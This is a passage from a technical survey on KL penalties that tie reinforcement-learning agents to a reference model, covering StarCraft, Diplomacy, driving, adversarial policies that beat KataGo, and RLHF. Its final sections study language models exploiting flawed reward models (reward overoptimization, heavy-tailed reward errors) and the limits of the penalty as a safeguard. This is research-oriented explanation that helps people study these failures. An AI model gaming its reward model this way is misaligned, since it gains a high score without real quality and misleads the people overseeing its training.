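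The student started as a copy of this human model. It received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the KL penalty applied throughout training. It could also receive extra rewards for following the summary of a randomly chosen human game. One of these depended on the edit distance between the student's build order and the human's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Another depended on the number of differences between the two lists. Each extra reward was active 25% of the time, and in some games the student had no summary to follow and chose its own strategy.

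The KL penalty and the extra rewards encourage different kinds of imitation. If one player in a hundred opens with a certain strategy, the human model gives that opening a low probability, so the penalty discourages it. The build-order reward, however, makes the student practise the opening whenever training samples a game that used it.

### A league of opponents

The student's opponents came from a league that stored frozen copies of the agents as they trained. The main agents, one for each of the game's three factions, played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen copies. The remaining 15% were mostly against opponents they could no longer beat.

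For games against stored opponents, the league chose harder opponents more often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p is a positive number, so an opponent that always loses is never selected. If p = 1 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it meets them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games.

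Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Some were regularly reset to copies of the human model and trained again. According to DeepMind (2019), the league began with only agents trained on human games. The main agents therefore faced opponents close to their teacher, but only while those opponents could still win.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official server. Its average rating across the three factions was about 6,050, compared with 3,699 for the human model, which placed above 84% of players. The KL penalty applied throughout training, so a permanent imitation term doesn't always hold a student near its teacher's level, although constant weights of 1 and 2 did in the kickstarting experiments.

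Under the rules, AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and could aim some actions outside its camera view more precisely. Vinyals and colleagues report that it didn't seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human model for that.

### How much the human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human data helped by doing shorter training runs on one map, where both players used the same faction. The table gives Elo ratings, where higher means stronger.

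| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Human model alone, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the human model | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the strategy summaries | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts rates 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent rates 418. Without human data, the student therefore remained weaker than "Very Easy".

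A student that started as a copy of the human model and trained only to win gained 84 rating points over it. Adding the KL penalty raised the gain to 464 points, so the student beat its teacher by a much larger margin when it was also rewarded for staying close to the teacher's play. The strategy summaries added another 140 points.

Vinyals and colleagues give an explanation based on exploration. Suppose a student has learned to win with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training discourages aircraft long before the student learns to use them well. The student is extremely unlikely to find a whole sequence of good aircraft moves by chance. Staying close to the human model keeps the student trying such options, because people use them.

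The ablation turns each use of human data on or off without varying its weight, so it doesn't show how large the penalty could be before it became harmful. The runs were also much shorter than the full training, and a student without human data might have improved with more time. The ratings have no error margins.

*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did vary the weight in a purely competitive game. It trained teams of simulated drones with a KL penalty towards their own earlier policy rather than towards human play. Without the penalty, the win rate against that earlier policy stayed barely above zero. It rose above 50% with a weight of 0.0001, but performance quickly collapsed at 0.01. This paper also attributes the failure without the penalty to wins alone being too sparse a signal.

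In a two-player game where one side wins and the other loses, human data helps an agent learn but doesn't define good play. If such a game is balanced, an ideal self-play algorithm finds a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee doesn't hold in games where players also need to cooperate.

### Why self-play alone did poorly in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, stay where it is, carry another unit across water or support another unit, including another player's. An attack usually needs support to succeed, so players need allies, even though only one of them can win. These experiments used the no-press version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their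 intentions through their orders.

If nobody wins, each player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further through self-play. The self-play version did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

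Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, with no human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck, so a lack of skill or training can't easily explain its results in the full game. In the table, SearchBot is an earlier agent that looks one turn ahead with the help of a human model. The "human start" agent began its self-play training from networks trained on human games.

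| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone DORA agent beat the weak DipNet agents but scored less than an equal share against SearchBot agents. A lone SearchBot agent did far worse against DORA agents. Even two DORA agents trained the same way from different random starts couldn't play well together.

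This is because support counts only if it exactly matches the supported order. If one ally supports an attack on one province while the other attacks a different province, the support is wasted. Either attack might work if both players chose it, so self-play can settle on either. People have their own habits, and an agent trained only with copies of itself can't learn them. The human-start agent did well among human-like opponents because it began with many of these habits.

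### A small example of shared conventions

A simplified game shows how a KL penalty can fix this. Two allies can attack in the north or the south. Each earns 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. People go north 90% of the time. A student trained only with copies of itself can learn to go north or south, since either choice earns the full reward in training. With a human partner, a student that always goes north earns 0.9 on average, while one that always goes south earns 0.1.

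The student and its copies now also receive a KL penalty of strength β for departing from the human frequencies. From the closed form given earlier, the odds of going south are the human odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is how much more going south earns than going north. If all the copies currently go south, d is 1.

With β = 0.1, the odds of going south are about 2,400 to 1, and the copies stay there. With β = 0.2, the odds fall to about 16 to 1, so a copy goes south 94% of the time. This makes the south slightly less attractive to its partner, whose probability of going south drops to 90%. That makes the south less attractive again, and the copies gradually switch to the north.

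| Penalty strength β | What self-play can settle on | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always north or always south | 0.90 or 0.10 |
| 0.1 | Almost always north or almost always south | 0.90 or 0.10 |
| 0.2 | North 99.9% of the time | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | North 98% | 0.89 |
| 2 | North 93% | 0.85 |
| Imitation only | North 90% | 0.82 |

In this game, any β above about 0.18 rules out the wrong convention. A much larger β lowers the score, because the student also copies the 10% of cases in which people go south. The best β is therefore above zero but well short of pure imitation. A smaller β can also work if the student starts out playing like a person, but the reward won't bring it back if it drifts to the other convention.

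### Searching close to the human model

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the penalty while the agent chose its moves rather than while it learned. Their method, piKL, maximises

u(π) − β·KL(π‖π_T)

where u is the expected score and π_T is the human model. The paper writes the weight as λ, but it is the penalty strength β of the background section.

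On each turn, the human model proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates the scores each combination of orders would lead to. The method then simulates many rounds of the turn. In each round, every player favours orders that have done well so far against the others' choices, with a bonus for orders the human model considers likely. The agent plays according to its average choice over all the rounds. These simulations don't update either network, so the method is planning with a mixed reward rather than reinforcement learning.

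The effect of β depends on how much the orders' scores differ. If one order scores 0.02 more than another, β = 0.1 multiplies the human model's odds of choosing it over the other by only 1.2. With β = 0.001, the factor is nearly 500 million, and the human model matters only between orders of almost equal value.

Jacob and colleagues had the agent play 700 games at each setting against six copies of the human model. They also checked how often its preferred orders matched those of people in 226 other games. Search without a penalty scored higher than the human model but matched people less often. At β = 0.1, piKL matched people about as often as the human model did and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and matched people about 6% more often. DORA matched human orders only 29.1% of the time.

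The result was less clear with more varied opponents. In games among eight different agents, piKL at β = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and the best agent without a penalty averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The two agents also used different search algorithms.

Jacob and colleagues ran a related test in chess and Go, where players have no allies to coordinate with. A standard search algorithm for these games already keeps its choices close to those of the model that guides it, and they varied how strongly it does so. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the move a person had played.

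| Strength of the pull | Chess, players rated about 1900 | Go, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Some search made the program a better predictor of people, probably because people look ahead too. For weaker chess players, rated about 1100, the best setting was 5 rather than 2, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more. Many of the settings also improved play, and with some the program won more than 90% of games against the human model while still predicting people better than that model did. Imitation alone, by contrast, tends to produce a player weaker than the people it copies. The chess model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays below their level in all but the fastest games.

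### Assuming that others play more like people

A single β has to describe both how the agent should play and how it expects everyone else to play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates the two. In its search, each simulated player draws a new β every round from a set of values, usually 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The higher the β, the more closely the player sticks to human habits instead of pursuing its own score. The agent chooses its own orders with β = 0.0001. The search doesn't assume the other players know this value, so their simulated choices still respond to the whole range.

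On the first turn, all the values are higher and the agent itself uses 0.01. This makes its openings more varied and more like those of people.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used this search during self-play, so that the networks learned from games in which everyone played somewhat like a person. The human model, trained on about 46,000 online games, stayed frozen. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low drew β from 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High drew it from 0.01 and 0.1.

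The team first tested these agents in a mixed population of programs.

| Agent | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human penalty | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human penalty | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from a human start, with a frozen human model to propose moves | 20% |
| BRBot | Games against the human model | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human start | 15% |
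| HedgeBot | Human networks with search, no self-play | 14% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

DNVI and Diplodocus both started from networks trained on human games, but only Diplodocus kept a penalty for departing from human play, and it scored almost twice as much. DNVI's moves became less and less human as it trained, whereas Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well. As with AlphaStar, starting from a human model wasn't enough. DNVI also used a different search algorithm in training, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference in score. The test population included several agents that used piKL-style search, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

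The penalty had to be part of the training to help much. Adding the new search to networks trained only on human games made little difference to the score, but it raised the score a lot for networks that had used the search in training.

The two versions of Diplodocus did about equally well, although the lowest β used to train one was 100 times larger than the lowest used to train the other. When tested, both used the same low β for their own orders. These results therefore support including human-like players in the simulation more than they support any particular weight on the agent's own moves.

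### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Forty-three participants, including the four agents, played at least five games, and the table shows selected results for this group.

| Participant | Rank by rating | Average score | Games |
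|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player game, scored slightly less than an equal share. The tournament shows that Diplodocus plays at expert level, and its ranking of the agents agrees with the larger test among programs. The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot.

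BRBot is the natural alternative to penalizing departures from human play. It trained to maximize its score against six players who all followed the human model, and this rewarded it for learning human conventions. In the small north/south game, this method would find the right answer immediately. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did worse in Diplomacy. The human model makes more serious mistakes than people do, so BRBot learned to rely on mistakes that real opponents rarely make. It could also learn tricks that work only against that model.

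Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak". They agreed more about DORA, which one expert criticised for misjudging what people were likely to do. BRBot tried to signal friendship to everyone at once, which the same expert considered no better than sending no signal.

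### Later games and self-driving cars

Language models have since changed how researchers build Diplomacy agents. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with planning and reached human level in the version with conversation. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned for the game beat Cicero in the no-press version, which has no conversation, with 1.5% of the data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had general language models play the full game without special training. Such models have already learned a great deal from human text, so researchers don't have to supply human conventions through a separate model of the game.

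The human penalty has remained useful in other cooperative tasks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so hints depend heavily on shared conventions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used a range of β values to model players of different skill, then trained a partner for those players with a penalty that also kept the partner close to human play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built stand-ins for human players with KL weights between 0.1 and 0.3. Agents trained the same way but without the penalty coordinated much worse with human-like partners.

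Driving has a similar problem, since a car can reach its destination safely in many ways that other drivers wouldn't expect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars through self-play. A car earned +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This ordinary task reward takes the place of the competition term, since the car isn't trying to beat anyone. A KL penalty kept the car's behavior close to that of a frozen model of human driving.

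They varied the amount of human driving behind the frozen model and tested the cars among recordings of real traffic.

| Human driving data | Collisions caused by the car | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None, no penalty | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut the collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. A model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving still caused collisions in 1.6% of cases. The remaining collisions were also milder, with only 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without the penalty. The cars also drove less hastily, averaging 64 steps per trip instead of 38.

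The penalty also made the cars leave the road about twice as often. The students still drove far better than the models they were imitating, so a teacher built from so little data can supply conventions even if it supplies little skill. Cornelisse and colleagues don't yet know how bad such a teacher can be before it stops helping. The recorded cars also can't react, so some drive into the student's path and leave it no room to respond. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the students with a human penalty caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

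## Go programs trained to beat one fixed opponent

In StarCraft and Diplomacy, a penalty kept the students close to human play while they learned to win. A student trained with no imitation term against a single frozen opponent can learn to win without learning to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such a student against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

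KataGo takes the teacher's place here, but only as the opponent to beat. The student, or attacker, is rewarded for winning and not for imitating KataGo, so λ is 0. KataGo also doesn't grade the attacker's moves. Because the two play in the same game rather than in separate episodes, the attacker gains as much by making KataGo play badly as by playing well itself.

### How the attacker trained

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

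The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own turns in games against frozen versions of KataGo. During its search, a normal Go program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

An attacker that starts out playing randomly would lose every game to the full program, so it first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the latest version, the experimenters gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

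The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when two passes are made in a row. KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed, and the attacker then passed too, at a moment when the computer rules gave the attacker more points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

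They trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a different weakness, which also worked against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The experimenters also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

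### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it.

The attacker first builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10, and it could still have saved the ring until move 189. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

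KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs of this kind have trouble judging ring-shaped groups. These groups are very rare in normal games, so KataGo would have had little training on them in self-play.

### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

A Go novice on the team played the second attacker twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

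Elo ratings convert win rates into differences in strength, and a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is more than 600 points above the best human player even at 512 visits. An Elo rating based only on games against KataGo would therefore put the attacker at least 1,200 points above the best human. Such ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. Here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. Testing the attacker against a third player is an easy way to detect such a cycle.

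The attacker did little better against other strong programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But the weakness itself wasn't unique to KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and beat it again after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

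In ordinary play, people need a head start against the best programs. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones in a match against KataGo in July 2026. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts their value at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game and won the next two (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can beat today's best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke also claimed that the same approach would have beaten AlphaGo, but nobody has tested that claim.

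### Defences that stop only the known attack

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, a new version with 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on hand-made positions. The second was nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against that defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness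 came from the way a convolutional network processes the board, by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
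| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more. The defences also made some ring attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study.

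After each round, a defender with at least 16 visits usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the next attacker varied the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these rings similar and equally easy to handle, but the defenders had to learn each kind separately.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against itself faces a single opponent, which shares its strengths and blind spots, and may never have a reason to build or attack a ring. If so, KataGo and the attacker have weaknesses for a similar reason, because both learned from too narrow a range of opponents.

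### Imitating an opponent to predict it

The KataGo attacker could run its opponent's network to predict its moves. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) instead used imitation learning to predict an opponent's actions from its observed behaviour. Their attackers controlled simulated robots in four two-player games, including sumo wrestling and a game where one robot must run past the other.

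The opponent, called the victim, stays frozen. A separate network, the imitator, trains alongside the attacker and learns to predict the victim's next action. At each step, the attacker receives this prediction along with its view of the game. The attacker's reward is its own game reward minus the victim's. Acting like the victim earns no reward, so imitation changes the attacker's input but not its goal.

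In a second version, the imitator also learns to reduce the attacker's reward, which makes it a stronger copy of the victim. The table shows what percentage of 1,000 rounds each opponent won against the same victim. APL is an earlier attack with a similar reward but no imitator.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | APL | With imitator | With stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
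| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The imitator helped a lot in Sumo Humans and a little in Kick and Defend, but not in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, all the attackers in the last three columns mostly drew because, as Bui and colleagues explain, the victim can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the ordinary opponent averaged −0.05 and both attackers with an imitator averaged −0.17, so by this measure training specifically against the victim made the result worse.

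In another test, the experimenters removed the victim from the attacker's view. APL's win rate in Sumo Humans fell from 36% to 1%, while the win rate of the attacker with the basic imitator fell only from 73% to 69%. The imitator could still see the victim, so its predictions evidently gave the attacker much of the missing information. For Kick and Defend, the paper reports the same figures for every method whether or not the attacker could see the victim, which may be a mistake.

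Wang and colleagues also considered a learned predictor for Go, but expected it to need more data than the tens of millions of steps used for the robots. In *Mimicking To Dominate*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) later adapted the idea to team games in which the opponents' actions are hidden, so their imitator predicts the opponents' next positions and condition instead. Agents with these predictions outperformed two leading methods in StarCraft battles, simulated football and a mining game.

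### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to reward a result that doesn't depend on the teacher, such as completing a household task, so that the student can't gain by confusing the teacher. But such rewards are often sparse, and the measure of success can also have weaknesses, as when language models train on flawed reward models. Go offers no such reward, because every result depends on an opponent. Self-play removes the fixed opponent, but KataGo acquired its blind spot through self-play.

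Another remedy is to train against several opponents. Bui and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the danger of having only one: a student that trains against an opponent who always plays rock will learn to play paper, and will then lose every round to scissors. Suppose half the training rounds are against a second frozen opponent, who always plays scissors. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, paper averages 0, scissors −0.5 and rock 0.5, so the student learns to play rock and loses to paper. The extra opponent has only changed which strategy beats the student, much as each round of defence in Go led to a new kind of ring.

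The set of opponents therefore has to keep growing to cover new weaknesses, as in AlphaStar's league, and this takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that might take less, because it searches for situations in which a program plays badly and doesn't need to train an attacker.

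Training against a mixture of opponents can also weaken a student against those it had already faced. Bui and colleagues retrained their victims against a mixture of the ordinary opponent and the attacker with the stronger imitator. In Sumo Ants, the victim's win rate against the ordinary opponent fell from 44% to 33%, and it still won only 20% of rounds against the attacker. In Kick and Defend, however, the victim's win rate rose from 71% to 87% against the ordinary opponent and from 10% to 91% against the attacker.

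The third remedy is an imitation term that keeps the student's play ordinary. Starting the student from ordinary play isn't enough. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker from an early version of KataGo, and it still learned the trick of setting up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. The patched KataGo wasn't allowed to pass, so it had to move. The same attacker lost to the unpatched program.

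Neither Go study tried a lasting penalty, but a rough calculation shows what such a penalty could do. Suppose a copy of KataGo wins half its games against KataGo, while a trick wins 97% but needs 50 moves that KataGo gives a probability of 1% each. Each of these moves adds log 100, or 4.6, to the KL divergence, for a total of 230. The trick earns more than copying only if the penalty strength β is below 0.47/230, or about 0.002. A sound improvement that needs five such moves and wins 60% of games earns more than copying if β is below about 0.004. Setting β to 0.003 would therefore rule out the trick and allow the improvement.

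However, the penalty only measures how unusual the moves are. At the same β, it would also rule out a sound new style of play that needed 50 unusual moves, while a trick that needed only five would still gain more reward than it lost to the penalty.

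## Language models kept close to a reference model while they pursue a flawed reward

In the rough calculation for Go, a lasting KL penalty ruled out a trick because it needed many unusual moves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same kind of penalty is meant to protect against errors in the reward. The reward model that scores the student's answers was trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores therefore only approximate what people want, and some answers score much higher than they should. Developers hope these errors are small for answers similar to the reference model's.

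The reference model is the fixed teacher in this design. Its probabilities for each token serve as intermediate evaluations and supply the imitation term. The competition term is the reward model's score, which doesn't compare the student with the reference. Keeping the student close to the reference protects against a flawed reward only if a student that close can't gain much from the reward's errors.

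### When the measured score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a student's quality changes as it optimizes for a flawed reward. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each student, a GPT-3 model, on a smaller model's scores and tracked the gold model's scores for the student's answers.

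As a student moved away from its starting point, its measured score kept rising, but its gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point, the gain in gold score closely followed

d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. This curve peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when log d = a/b. A student that continues to about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak is therefore no better than when it started. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. A larger student started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

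These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the student had moved. A stronger penalty made the student settle closer to the reference model. At any given distance, it also raised the measured score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, though the experimenters warn that this result may depend on their other training settings.

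A penalty can therefore stop a student before its quality falls, but someone has to know where quality peaks. The measured score doesn't show this, so finding the peak takes new human judgements. Developers could also use these judgements to retrain the reward model between rounds of training. If the fitted curve stays the same in each round and the distances add up, k rounds add b·d·log k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it.

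Later methods skip the separate reward model and train the student directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. One suspected cause of the decline was that students learn to write longer answers. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

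### A few answers with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

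Suppose the reference model's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail. The student copies the reference model, except that it raises this probability to 10/t. The student's average measured reward then rises by at least 10, because a share 10/t of its answers gain at least t each. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the divergence required for a light tail, where the reference model's probability is e⁻ᵗ.

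| Size of error t | Student's answers with such an error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, larger errors are so much rarer that seeking them out does not reduce the required divergence. With a heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the student seeks larger errors. In the last row, the student behaves like the reference model in 99,999 of 100,000 answers, but its measured reward is at least 10 higher. This would be more rewarding than copying even with a penalty strength β of 30,000, and for any β, a large enough t would have the same result. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value has a light tail, it can hardly rise at such a small divergence, so the student gets a very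 high score with almost no real improvement.

The proof shows that such students exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. It also depends on how heavy the tails are, so Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They examined the scores of 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores appeared light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result on random tokens. A targeted search found a text that scored 2.24, compared with a usual score of 0.33, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A student that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse errors.

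Light-tailed errors help only under further conditions. If they are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. But quality fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related.

A variant of one of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers with a quality between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers exactly. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, because errors that large are much more common than answers that good.

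Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior belief on evidence. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. But a cap can introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading program's reward would not change with profits or losses beyond the cap.

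### Acts that a predictor can't rule out

The reference model can also be a weak point, because it only predicts what the people who wrote its training text would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can therefore be unreliable for a capable student, even when those people are entirely safe.

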